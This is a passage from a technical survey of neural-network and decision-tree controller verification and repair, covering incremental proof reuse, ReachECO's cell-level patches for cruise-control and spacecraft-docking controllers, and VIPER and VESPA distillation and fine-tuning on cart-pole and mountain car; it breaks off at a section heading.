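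Removing weights and neurons lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.17% to 98.94%. Xiao and colleagues describe the accuracy of their final digit networks as state of the art. Verification was also fast on small colour photographs, at 13.5 s per image, but the verifier could prove only 45.93% of the answers robust to changes of 2/255 per pixel.

Training for stable neurons can limit a controller, because a ReLU network whose neurons are all stable on a set is linear on that set. An image classifier needs stability only in a tiny region around each image, but a controller's reachable set may move through a large part of the state space. Forcing every neuron to be stable over all of it would make the controller linear there. A linear controller would be enough for the quadrotor task above, but not for tasks that need different responses in different regions. Later methods train on the verifier's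 bounds for the network's output or for whole reachable sets, which tightens those bounds without requiring each neuron to be stable.

### Reusing an earlier proof

After a repair changes the network's weights, most verifiers start again from the beginning. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) speed up the second check by reusing the case splits from the first.

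The tool IVAN builds on branch and bound, the standard method for exact verification. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks a neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, repeating this until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. The splits form a tree, and the final cases, called leaves, together make up the proof. In one example with four neurons, the verifier needed four splits and computed nine bounds. Five of these belonged to leaves, and the other four were too loose to be useful.

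After a small weight change, the same splits usually still work, so IVAN starts from the leaves of the old tree. In the example, it computes five bounds instead of nine. This step alone always saves less than half the bounds, because a tree with k splits has 2k + 1 nodes, of which k + 1 are leaves. IVAN therefore also removes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time, which reduces the number of bounds in the example to three.

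The result is still a full proof for the new network, because IVAN recomputes every bound with the new weights and takes only the choice of splits from the old proof. Poor splits slow verification but can't make the verdict wrong.

On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster than verifying from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on the ACAS Xu networks. The largest speed-up was 43-fold. For ACAS Xu, IVAN reused divisions of the input box instead of on-off cases.

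Ugare and colleagues prove that the two trees are identical if the weight changes stay within a certain bound. With larger changes, the trees still tend to be similar, but reuse can help less as the networks become more different. The method also requires both networks to have the same architecture. APRNN's repairs meet this requirement, but REASSURE's do not, because its patches add neurons. Reuse is particularly well suited to checking that a repair preserves the rules the network obeyed before, because those rules already have complete proofs.

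Another option is to verify possible changes in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval and verifies all the networks in that range together. For example, suppose a network outputs w · x for x between 0 and 1, w is 0.8, and the output must not exceed 1. A proof for every w from 0.6 to 1 also covers any later repair that keeps w in that range. Wider intervals allow larger repairs but loosen the bounds, so the first proof is more likely to fail. If a repair changes only the last layer, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's ACAS Xu repair did, the method can also reuse its results for all the earlier layers.

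Some information from an old proof is unsafe to reuse after a repair. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records conflicts, which are combinations of on-off settings that the verifier has ruled out, so that later searches can skip them. These conflicts depend on the network's weights. If a repair changes the weights, a combination that was impossible may become possible, and a search that skips it could miss a counterexample. The verifier would have to prove each conflict again before reusing it.

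These methods all check a network on its own. In a closed loop, a repair also changes the later reachable sets, but a grid makes it easier to see how much of the old analysis still holds. If a repair changes the action only in certain cells, every reachable set remains valid up to the step at which the system can first enter one of those cells. Kresse and colleagues use this with controllers that are constant on each cell and compile into Boolean circuits. After each repair, their method resumes the reachability analysis at the earliest affected step. Retraining a network such as Trainify's leaves less of the analysis to reuse, because all the cells share the same weights and an update can change the action in any of them.

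## Adaptive cruise control: patches derived from a failed proof

A failed reachability analysis shows which cells of a grid the system may enter at each step and where it may first become unsafe, which is much of the information needed for a repair. Kresse and colleagues use this information in ReachECO, a method that changes a controller's action in selected cells until the closed-loop proof succeeds. ReachECO is named after engineering change orders, the small corrections that chip designers make to a finished circuit instead of redesigning it.

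### A controller made of lookup tables

ReachECO works with controllers that output a single action in each cell. For the repair to stay local, we must also be able to change the action in one cell and leave the others alone. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, introduced a suitable type of controller, which uses table lookups instead of the multiplications in an ordinary network. It computes an action in four stages:

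1. It compares each measurement with a fixed list of thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold that the measurement reaches and a 0 for each of the others. With thresholds at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 m, a gap of 6 m becomes 1, 1, 0.
2. Each table in the first layer reads six of these bits and returns the bit stored for that combination, so a table has 2⁶ = 64 entries. Tables in the next layer do the same with the first layer's outputs.
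3. For each action, a counter adds up the ones in its share of the last layer.
4. A final table converts the count s into an action, a = α(s/n − ½) + β, where n is the number of tables counted and α and β are learned constants.

With n = 128, α = 2 and β = 0, for example, a count of 96 gives an action of 0.5.

The thresholds divide the states into a grid. All states in a cell produce the same bits and therefore the same action. The cruise controllers have 81 thresholds for the gap and 81 for the relative speed, which makes 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells, each about 2.5 m by 5 m/s.

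The table entries are zeros and ones, so they have no ordinary gradient, and training uses an approximate one. Training also learns which bits each table takes as input. Kresse and Lampert compared these controllers with ordinary networks on five simulated walking and running tasks. Median returns were similar on four of them, including a humanoid with 376 measurements, where the circuit scored 6,100 and the network 6,200. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the circuit learned to run but scored only 7,500, compared with the network's 11,500. A circuit with 16 times as many tables per layer and finer thresholds reached about 10,300. Training takes far more computation than running the finished circuit, and some tasks evidently need a large circuit.

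### Searching backwards from a failed box

For the forward analysis, Kresse and colleagues wrote their own version of BBReach, a tool by Tian and colleagues. For each box of reachable states, their version computes a box containing all possible states at the next control step and a tube containing all states in between. An action passes the one-step test if the tube does not overlap the unsafe set and the next box does not overlap the known losing set. At the start, the known losing set may contain only the unsafe set.

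The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes step by step until the controller's action fails the one-step test in some box.
2. Search for another action that passes the test from that box.
3. If there is none, go back to the box one step earlier and search for two safe steps in a row. If that fails too, go back again and search for three.
4. Once every failing box has a safe continuation, choose one action for each cell so that all the continuations work together.
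5. Resume the forward analysis at the earliest step that the changes affect.

If the reachable set stops growing, the proof holds for unlimited time. Otherwise it holds up to a chosen number of steps, T. ReachECO returns "unknown" if it goes back to the first step and still finds no solution.

Kresse and colleagues call each search a continuation game, because the controller's choices alternate with outcomes that it can't choose. For two steps from a box B₀, the condition is:

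there is a safe action a₀ from B₀ such that, for every box B₁ that a₀ can lead to, there is a safe action a₁ from B₁

A single action can lead to several boxes because the next set of states may cross a cell boundary. Each piece then needs its own safe action.

Some failures disappear without any change to the controller. The forward analysis merges boxes that fall in the same cell, and the merged box can contain states that were in none of the original boxes. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging. If the failure is gone, it turns off merging for that cell at that step and continues.

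### A two-step braking game

In the cruise-control task, the controller acts every 0.1 s and can brake at up to 100 m/s². With g for the gap in metres, w for the closing speed in m/s and a for the braking, the next state is:

g′ = g − 0.1w + 0.005a and w′ = w − 0.1a

Suppose a faulty controller never brakes, and the car is 5 m behind the one ahead and closing at 20 m/s. The gap is 3 m after one step, 1 m after two and −1 m after three, so the one-step test fails at 1 m. Even full braking from there would leave a gap of −0.5 m. Since no action at 1 m can prevent a collision, ReachECO goes back to the state with a gap of 3 m. For simplicity, each box in this example is a single state and the braking options are multiples of 20 m/s².

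| Braking in the first step | Gap after it | Closing speed after it | Gap needed to stop | Gap after a second step with full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 m | 20 m/s | 2.00 m | −0.5 m |
| 20 | 1.1 m | 18 m/s | 1.62 m | −0.2 m |
| 40 | 1.2 m | 16 m/s | 1.28 m | 0.1 m |
| 60 | 1.3 m | 14 m/s | 0.98 m | 0.4 m |
| 80 | 1.4 m | 12 m/s | 0.72 m | 0.7 m |
| 100 | 1.5 m | 10 m/s | 0.50 m | 1.0 m |

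Braking at 40 or more wins the two-step game, but braking at 40 only delays the collision. The car is then 0.1 m away and closing at 6 m/s, and it needs 0.18 m to stop. If the repair used 40, the resumed forward analysis would find this new failure and start another search.

Knowing the losing set would have shortened the search. It contains every state whose gap is at most w²/200, the distance needed to stop. Not braking at 3 m leads to a gap of 1 m, where the car needs 2 m to stop, so the one-step test would already have failed at 3 m. A one-step search from there would also have ruled out braking at 40.

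ReachECO can build this set as it runs. When every action the repair may use leads from a box entirely into the known losing set, ReachECO adds the box and then tries to add the whole cell. Over-approximation doesn't invalidate this step, because if the computed next box lies inside the losing set, so do the true next states. If the permitted actions exclude one that would keep the car safe, ReachECO may count a state as losing when it isn't. That can make a repair more cautious or prevent one, but can't make it unsafe.

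In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues similarly define a fault as a decision that can lead from a state where safety can still be guaranteed to one where it can't. In the example, the fault is the failure to brake at 3 m. Their repair loop only requires the policy to choose a different action in the state where the fault occurred, so the replacement may be another fault that a later round has to find. ReachECO, by contrast, accepts only actions for which it has found a safe continuation.

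### One action for each cell

Searches from different boxes can require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO keeps every safe continuation that a search finds. If one search permits braking at 40, 60, 80 or 100 in a cell and another permits at most 60, both 40 and 60 remain possible. If the other search permits only 20, no single action works, and ReachECO goes back one more step in one of the failures.

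CP-SAT, a solver for problems with yes-or-no and whole-number unknowns, chooses an action for each cell. It has one yes-or-no unknown for each pair of cell and action, must select exactly one action per cell, and looks for the smallest change from the original actions. If it can't prove within 60 s that its solution is the smallest change, ReachECO uses the best one found so far. After the final proof, ReachECO undoes the changes in any cells that the repaired system never reaches.

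The result is a small circuit that corrects the count before the final table converts it into an action. With π₀(x) for the original count, Δ_q for the correction in cell q, and g_q(x) equal to 1 inside that cell and 0 elsewhere, the new count is:

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x) · Δ_q

The patch identifies a cell from bits that the controller has already computed. For a gap between 5 and 7.5 m, for example, the bit for 5 m must be on and the bit for 7.5 m off. REASSURE's patches fade out just beyond the region they correct to keep the output continuous. A circuit controller's output already jumps from cell to cell, so ReachECO's patch can end exactly at the cell boundary. The patch runs alongside the original circuit and adds no delay.

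### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties. The first is soundness, which means that if ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the start set enters the unsafe set during the certified period. The proof assumes that the computed boxes and tubes contain every state the system can reach.

ReachECO also terminates if there are finitely many cells, actions and steps, and the solver finds a joint choice whenever one exists. Every failure produces a constraint that the current controller violates, so each repair rules out at least one of finitely many controllers. ReachECO sometimes drops an older constraint to resolve a conflict, but only when it adds one that begins at the first step. It never drops constraints that begin at the first step, so it can't cycle forever.

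This is a stronger result than any for retraining a neural network on counterexamples, where nobody has proved that the basic loop always ends. But it gives no useful bound on the running time, because with 6,724 cells and 12 choices in each (11 repair actions and the original action), the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits.

The third property is completeness relative to the verifier's bounds. Suppose some controller on the same grid passes the one-step test from every start box for all T steps, using the repair's final losing set. ReachECO then returns a certified controller, as long as its search tries that controller's actions and the solver doesn't run out of time. Trying every action would meet the search condition, but Kresse and colleagues call this "largely aspirational" because there may be too many. In practice, "unknown" can therefore mean that no repair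 exists, the bounds are too loose, the grid is too coarse, or the search tried too few actions.

### Five cruise controllers

The cruise-control task comes from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024). It is simpler than the competition's version because the car ahead holds a constant speed, the state consists of the gap and the relative speed, and the only safety requirement is that the cars never touch. It is also physically unrealistic, since its acceleration of 100 m/s² is about ten times that of gravity.

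Kresse and colleagues trained five circuit controllers with different random seeds. The reward was higher for gentle acceleration and fell by 2,000 points for a collision. Each controller crashed in 12% to 33% of its 1,000 simulated runs. The start set for the repair covered about 96% of the states in which the gap is under 100 m and shrinking but a collision is still avoidable. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved each one safe for unlimited time.

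Mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, and nearly all of the gain seems to come from avoided crashes. If a crashed run scores about −2,000, which fits the reported averages and their spread, the runs without a crash averaged about 3,880 before the repair. The average over all runs after the repair was almost the same, even though it included the difficult starts that used to end in a collision. Apart from avoiding crashes, the repaired controllers therefore perform about as well as before.

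Kresse and colleagues also measured how much knowing the losing set helps, using a smaller start set with gaps under 30 m. Verification and repair together took an average of 163 s when ReachECO didn't expand the losing set, 29 s when it learned the set during the repair, 11 s when it started from a set computed in advance, and 3 s when it used the exact formula.

With gaps up to 100 m, some searches had to go back at least 11 steps. The highest closing speed in this start set is about 141 m/s, and stopping from there takes 14 steps even with full braking. Choosing among 11 actions at each of 11 steps gives about 285 billion sequences, too many to try, so Kresse and colleagues restricted the search to full braking, leaving one sequence to check. Starting with only the unsafe set, ReachECO then took 19 s. Starting with the exact losing set, it needed only one-step searches, so it could consider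 all 11 actions and took 2 s.

The choice of actions also affected the size of the repair. With the exact losing set, ReachECO changed 91 cells on average, and the patch added about 130 lookup tables to a circuit of about 1,270. With full braking only, it changed 153, so on average about 60 of those changes were not needed for the proof to succeed.

### Comparison with fine-tuning and REASSURE

Two of the comparison methods alternate a verifier with fine-tuning. Both train the controller to brake fully in the failing states and to keep its old actions in 100,000 safe situations. One uses BBReach and repairs the same circuit controllers as ReachECO. The other uses NCubeV, the verifier that Teuber and colleagues built, and repairs ordinary ReLU networks.

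NCubeV relies on a separate proof that the car stays safe forever if every action leaves enough distance to stop. It then checks that the network satisfies this rule in every state, which replaces the closed-loop problem with a step-wise one. The rule contains the same information as the losing set, so all the methods in the first four rows of the table start with that information.

The table gives averages for gaps up to 100 m. The last column uses a scale from −1 (full acceleration) to 1 (full braking).

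| Method | Controller | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO, losing set known | Circuit | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning with BBReach | Circuit | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning with NCubeV | ReLU | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE with NCubeV | ReLU | Not checked | 88 s, repair only | 1.2% | 0.003 |
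| ReachECO, only unsafe set known | Circuit | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | ReLU | No | 47 s, repair only | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The clearest comparison is between ReachECO and fine-tuning with BBReach, because both repaired the same controllers. Fine-tuning changed the action in almost every state, and its average change was nine times as large as ReachECO's, even though its training data included the old safe actions. The changes spread to other cells because all cells share the same lookup tables.

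The 47.8% for the ReLU networks needs more caution because an action counts as changed if it differs by more than 0.000001. Retraining a ReLU network can easily shift its output by a tiny amount over large regions, while a circuit's output changes only in whole steps. The mean change was 0.036 for both the retrained ReLU networks and ReachECO, so the ReLU networks' behaviour changed just as much overall, but in smaller amounts spread over more states. ReachECO's advantages here are that it is faster and leaves most actions exactly the same.

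Teuber and colleagues had already retrained one of these networks on its failures. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. They started about 13% of the new training runs in the unsafe regions and repeated the process twice. NCubeV then proved the network safe except at gaps below 8 cm, where they suggest using a backup controller that brakes. In Kresse and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning towards a known correct action left no such exception, but it took about half an hour on average.

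REASSURE made the smallest change, 1.2%, but Kresse and colleagues tested it on only one network. That network crashed in 12.7% of simulated runs, compared with an average of 24.6% for the circuits, so it probably needed less correction. The patched network also has no certificate, because NCubeV doesn't support its architecture. This is a limitation of the software, since a network patched with Fu and Li's method is still a ReLU network, which Teuber and colleagues' method covers in theory. A version of NCubeV that supported patched networks might well prove the repair correct, although the patch's 2,350 extra parameters would make the check harder.

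STLGym had the hardest task because it starts without the losing set and doesn't use a verifier. Kresse and colleagues trained the ReLU network for another 200,000 steps, using the smallest gap so far in the run as the reward and starting 10% of the runs close to the losing set. They tested ten stages of training in each of five repetitions, and collisions still occurred at every stage. Return also fell sharply in some repetitions, perhaps partly because the new reward doesn't favour gentle acceleration.

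### Spacecraft docking and a car among obstacles

The docking task has four state variables, which give a spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane. The speed limit falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m from the docking point to 0.2 m/s on arrival. The start set is larger than the one in the 2025 verification competition, where no tool could verify the whole set. ReachECO had to follow the spacecraft for more than 850 steps before every run reached the dock.

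Kresse and colleagues certified all three of their docking controllers. One passed without changes. Another had never failed in simulation but needed changes in five cells, which left its reported average return the same. The third had failed in 24.1% of simulated runs from the start set. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells in about 65 minutes, and the controller's return rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.06.

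Correcting those 3,309 cells added about 6,400 lookup tables to a circuit of 6,900, nearly doubling it. The cells are less than 0.001% of the grid, but that percentage understates the repair. With 161 thresholds for each variable, the grid has about 690 million cells, and the spacecraft never enters most of them. Using the reachable set still kept the patch much smaller, because correcting every potentially dangerous cell, reachable or not, would have added at least 120,000 tables.

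Repairs were easy to find in this task. Only 21 searches had to go two steps ahead, and none went further. Kresse and colleagues also gave ReachECO a backup controller that aims for the dock at 0.15 m/s and proposes an action in each state, so ReachECO didn't have to find the manoeuvres itself.

The third task again uses the car that must steer past two obstacles. Its controller never failed in 1,000 simulated runs but did not pass verification. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 s, using 1,358 one-step searches, 88 two-step searches and seven three-step searches. It could change only the steering, for which it had eight options. The repair changed 39 of 40,000 cells, and the controller then passed verification. Kresse and colleagues show sample runs before and after the repair but don't report the return.

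### Rare faults or loose bounds

The cruise controllers and the third docking controller had real faults, since they failed in simulation. For the car and the docking controller with five changed cells, the evidence doesn't settle whether there was a real fault. A thousand random runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of runs fail. The simulated car almost never entered some of the repaired cells, so random runs provide little evidence about what would happen there.

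Rare faults of this kind do exist. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. They found the problem only through verification.

Loose bounds are also a plausible explanation for the car. ReachECO uses a box to bound the car's position between two control steps. It divides the one-second step into ten parts and assumes that the car may move in any direction at its top speed during each part. At 1 m/s, this widens the box by 0.1 m on every side, including behind the car. If the widened box touches an obstacle, ReachECO repeats the check with 100 parts, which reduces the margin to 0.01 m. That removes most of the slack within a step, but the boxes can still grow from one step to the next.

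To find out whether the original controller is really unsafe, we could start simulations inside the failing boxes or divide the start set into smaller pieces. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the competition tool CORA simulates random runs first and attempts a safety proof only if none of them fails. Here, 1,000 random runs had already found no violations, so a targeted search would be more useful. If it found a collision, the fault would be real. Smaller pieces could give tighter bounds, and if those proved the original controller safe, the repair would be unnecessary.

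When a repair changes only a few cells, accepting it may take less effort than finding out whether the fault was real. Accepting it without checking is reasonable as long as someone measures the return afterwards. The five changes to the docking controller did not measurably reduce its return, but the effect of the repair on the car's return is unknown.

ReachECO's bounds also limit where it can be used. Kresse and colleagues derived separate formulas for each of the three tasks, so a new system needs new formulas, and a mistake in them would invalidate the proof. They describe the bounds as relatively coarse because they chose them for speed on graphics processors. Long searches were practical only with extra knowledge, such as the losing set or a reliable emergency action like full braking. Many systems have neither. The three tasks have at most four state variables. The same type of controller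 can learn to control a humanoid with 376 measurements, but it is unclear whether the method could repair a controller for a system close to that size.

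## Cart-pole and mountain car: decision trees in place of networks

ReachECO's circuit controllers have 6,724 cells for two state variables and about 690 million for four, because every threshold cuts across the whole state space. A decision tree also divides the state space into box-shaped cells with one action each, but each new threshold splits only one existing cell. Each internal node compares one measurement with a threshold to select one of two branches, and each leaf holds the action for one cell, so the tree has as many cells as leaves, however many measurements it uses.

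Cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, shows why decision trees help a verifier. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Suppose a tree pushes left if the pole is rotating to the left, and right otherwise. If a box of states has angular velocities between −0.05 and 0.05, the tree's threshold at zero cuts it into two smaller boxes. The action is constant in each one, so, as with a grid, the verifier needs bounds only for the motion. The cut is also exact, because the tree's boundaries and the sides of the box are parallel to the axes. The boundaries between a ReLU network's linear pieces usually run at an angle to the axes, so cutting along them turns boxes into more complicated shapes.

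The number of boxes can still grow quickly. A box that overlaps all L leaf regions of a tree becomes L boxes after one step, and each of these may split again at the next.

### Copying a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried one such method on cart-pole, and its return was only about 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs. Their own method, VIPER, trains a network first and then distils it into a tree:

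1. Run the network and record the states it visits and its action in each.
2. Fit a tree to the recorded data.
3. Run the tree. For each state it visits, record the action that the network would take there.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data so far and return to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 is needed because a tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches states that the network never visits. The network's runs contain no examples of how to recover from those states.

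An older imitation method, DAgger, follows the same steps but treats all mistakes alike. VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. Write V(s) for the return that the network collects from state s, and Q(s, a) for its return if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The weight of a state is:

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

For example, with the pole nearly upright, the network might collect a reward of 150 after the correct push and 148 after the wrong one, so the weight is 2. With the pole about to fall, the rewards might be 140 and 4, so the weight is 136. VIPER samples its training data in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears 68 times as often as the first.

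A small tree can't copy every action, so the weights prioritize the important ones. On the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. The trees can also become large on harder tasks. For HalfCheetah, the running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and achieved a return of 4,014, compared with the network's return of 4,189.

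### What the first proofs covered

On cart-pole, a decision tree with one test and two leaves reached the maximum return of 200. Bastani and colleagues gave the tree the task of moving the cart to the right without letting the pole drop too far. Using the SMT solver Z3, they proved in 1.5 s that the tree does this for ten steps from every start state in which all four variables are between −0.05 and 0.05.

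The proof covers only the first ten of the 200 steps in a full run. It also uses a linear approximation of the motion that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright, and it doesn't bound the approximation error. Z3 analysed all ten steps as one formula.

Bastani and colleagues obtained a stronger result on a simplified Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. If the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen within a fixed number of steps, the player never loses, so a proof over that many steps covers unlimited time. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test runs, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

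Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by hand and left automatic repair to future work. They found the region where the tree took a clearly bad action and added a node at the top that selects a safer action there. Z3 then proved in under 5 s that the repaired tree never loses. The new node changes the action only in that region, much like ReachECO's patches.

The original network did not fail on that counterexample, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether the network had faults of its own.

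Return also did not predict whether a controller was stable, meaning that the pole settles upright. When the task was only to balance the pole, a network and its tree both reached the maximum return, but neither was stable. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues used a planner as the teacher and put linear formulas in the leaves instead of constant actions. They then proved, again for an approximation of the dynamics, that the pole settles if every variable starts within 0.03 of zero.

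Constant actions make it hard to hold the pole still. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a tree distilled for this task keeps pushing the cart back and forth, while the network holds the pole at zero. The paper therefore measures how far the pole swings and how often the force changes direction, neither of which appears in the return.

### Programs instead of trees

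A short program can combine several measurements in one test and compute an action with a formula. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for programs that imitate a network and fit a template a person has written. Their cart-pole program pushes left if the sum of the cart's recent positions exceeds the pole's latest angular velocity, and right otherwise. An ordinary decision tree would need many thresholds to approximate this comparison.

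The programs performed worse than the networks on the tasks used for training. On cart-pole, where a score of 195 out of 200 counts as solving the task, the best program scored 183 and the network 198. On mountain car, where each step subtracts one point, the program scored −108 and the network −85. In a racing simulator, the program took 61.6 s per lap on one track and the network 54.3 s. But on four tracks not used for training, the programs completed every race, while the networks crashed in all of them.

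Verma and colleagues proved that the racing programs' commands stay within certain limits, and that the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 between steps if the engine speed has been nearly constant. These properties only constrain the commands step by step, so they don't rule out a crash.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, prove closed-loop safety while searching for a program that imitates the network. Their method picks a start state and looks for a linear formula that imitates the network. It then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate, which proves that the system never leaves a safe region under that formula. If it finds no certificate, it halves the range of start states around the chosen one and tries again. Each formula with a certificate becomes a branch of the program, and the method continues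 until the certified regions cover all the start states. In an example with two state variables x and y, the finished program outputs 0.39x − 1.41y in one region and 0.88x − 2.34y in the other.

The cart-pole program needed four branches, and finding them took about 17 minutes. The proof shows that, in a model that advances in steps of 0.01 s, the pole stays within 30 degrees of upright and the cart within 0.3 m of the centre indefinitely. This is a much longer guarantee than VIPER's ten steps, although the safety limits and the available forces differ.

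The program took 1,913 steps on average to bring the system to rest, while the network took 681 with the program as a shield. The shield replaces the network's action if it would lead outside the certified region. The network alone violated the limits in 47 of 1,000 runs. The shield prevented every violation by replacing 1,799 of the network's 5 million actions, about 0.04%. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the network for its performance, but it remains unrepaired and depends on the shield.

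Imitating a network can help even when the final controller is simple. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear controller directly for a pendulum with limited force, but it never met the safety requirement. When they instead searched for a linear formula that imitated a trained network, they quickly found one that met the requirement.

### Why a proof about the copy doesn't cover the network

A tree and a network that agree on most states can still behave differently in the few that matter for safety. Zhu and colleagues state that a program's safety proof does not carry over to the network it came from. But after an exact conversion, such as the one in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023), the tree gives the same action as the network in every state, so a proof about one covers the other.

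A distilled tree usually only approximates the network. Its fidelity is the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled networks that steer simulated drones, which exchange messages while they look for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. With five drones, each tree had about 1,800 tests and a fidelity of 97.9%. Without hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, fidelity was 78.2%.

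A model checker then calculated how likely the trees were to meet each of 18 requirements. They met 16, including all five on safety, and the collision probability was 0.3%, under the 1% limit. They failed one requirement on capturing all the targets in time and another on dividing up the work. The calculated probabilities are estimates rather than strict bounds, because the model includes only two drones at a time and represents the others by probabilities measured in simulation.

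Even a strict bound for the trees would tell us little about the networks. A run has up to 200 steps, so a drone's tree and network disagree about 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 times per run. If every disagreement could cause a collision, the only limit on the network's collision probability would be:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

No probability exceeds 1, so this bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. They instead simulated the networks and measured collisions in 0.2% of 10,000 runs. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred close to another drone, which helps explain the small difference. But the evidence for the networks then comes from ordinary simulation, which can be run without the trees.

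Safety can even get worse as agreement rises. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) used language models to write and edit the weights of small networks. In one run, the edits raised agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but made the network violate the safety requirement. After one round of feedback from a model checker, the network met the requirement again.

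Deploying the tree avoids having to transfer the proof, but the tree may have faults too. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a compact tree that performed as well as a much larger group of trees but let an overload develop in one scenario. The paper recommends treating the compact tree as a candidate controller and adding safeguards before any real use.

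### Near-perfect return without a proof

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verified cart-pole trees over 200 steps instead of ten. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The verifier cuts each reachable box along the tree's thresholds, moves each piece forward with interval arithmetic, and drops any box that lies inside another with the same action. It rounds every bound outwards, so its proofs hold despite floating-point rounding.

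They trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly by reinforcement learning. From each group they selected three with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. All six passed for the ten steps that Bastani and colleagues had checked, but none passed for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27.

The verifier had run out of memory in some cases, so König and colleagues also simulated the VIPER trees from 100 million random start states. They found real violations within 200 steps for 20 of the 21 trees, including two of the three with high returns.

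One of those two failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts, a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The probability that 1,000 test runs would include at least one such failure is:

1 − (1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012

So about one in 8,300 test campaigns of that size would reveal the fault. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 25 million runs. The failures also barely affect the return, because a tree that loses all 500 points in 12 of 100 million runs loses only 0.00006 points on average. The cart-pole reward therefore fails to identify the unsafe trees, even though it matches the safety requirement exactly, giving one point for every step without a violation.

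### Fine-tuning from the violating boxes

VESPA is also the name of König and colleagues' repair method. It is a counterexample-guided loop in which the counterexamples determine where new training runs begin:

1. Verify the tree, and store with each box the actions that led to it.
2. When a box leaves the safe set, take the violating part and trace it back through its last ten actions.
3. Fine-tune the tree by reinforcement learning. Start half of the runs in the regions found in step 2 and half in the ordinary start set.
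4. Verify the new tree. Keep it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before, then repeat.

König and colleagues chose to go back ten steps after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14. ReachECO searches backwards until it finds a safe continuation, while VESPA goes back a fixed number of steps and relies on training to find one. Some of VESPA's training runs may therefore begin in the losing set.

The runs from the ordinary start set are meant to preserve the tree's existing performance. They don't protect individual start states as ISAR does, so a previously safe state may become unsafe as long as the proof as a whole still covers enough steps.

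In mountain car, the car must reach the hilltop within 200 steps. A failure becomes certain only at the last step, but its cause may lie at the beginning, so VESPA traces each failure back to the start. It divides the start positions into 16,384 intervals and checks each separately. A new tree replaces the old one only if more intervals pass.

Mountain car also needs a different shape of set, because position and speed depend strongly on each other. VESPA uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides that can lie at an angle to the axes. Zonotopes follow linear motion exactly, but cutting them along a tree's thresholds requires an over-approximation.

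To measure how much the counterexamples contribute, König and colleagues ran a control that was identical except that every training run began in the ordinary start set. The control still used the verifier to decide which trees to keep.

| Task and training starts | Proved before | Proved after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, half from counterexamples | 63.8 steps | at least 92.7 steps | 496 | 423 |
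| Cart-pole, control | 63.8 steps | at least 85.2 steps | 496 | 477 |
| Mountain car, half from counterexamples | 0 of 60 runs | 53 of 60 runs | 84 | 92 |
| Mountain car, control | 0 of 60 runs | 46 of 60 runs | 84 | 92 |

### Cart-pole: longer proofs and lower return

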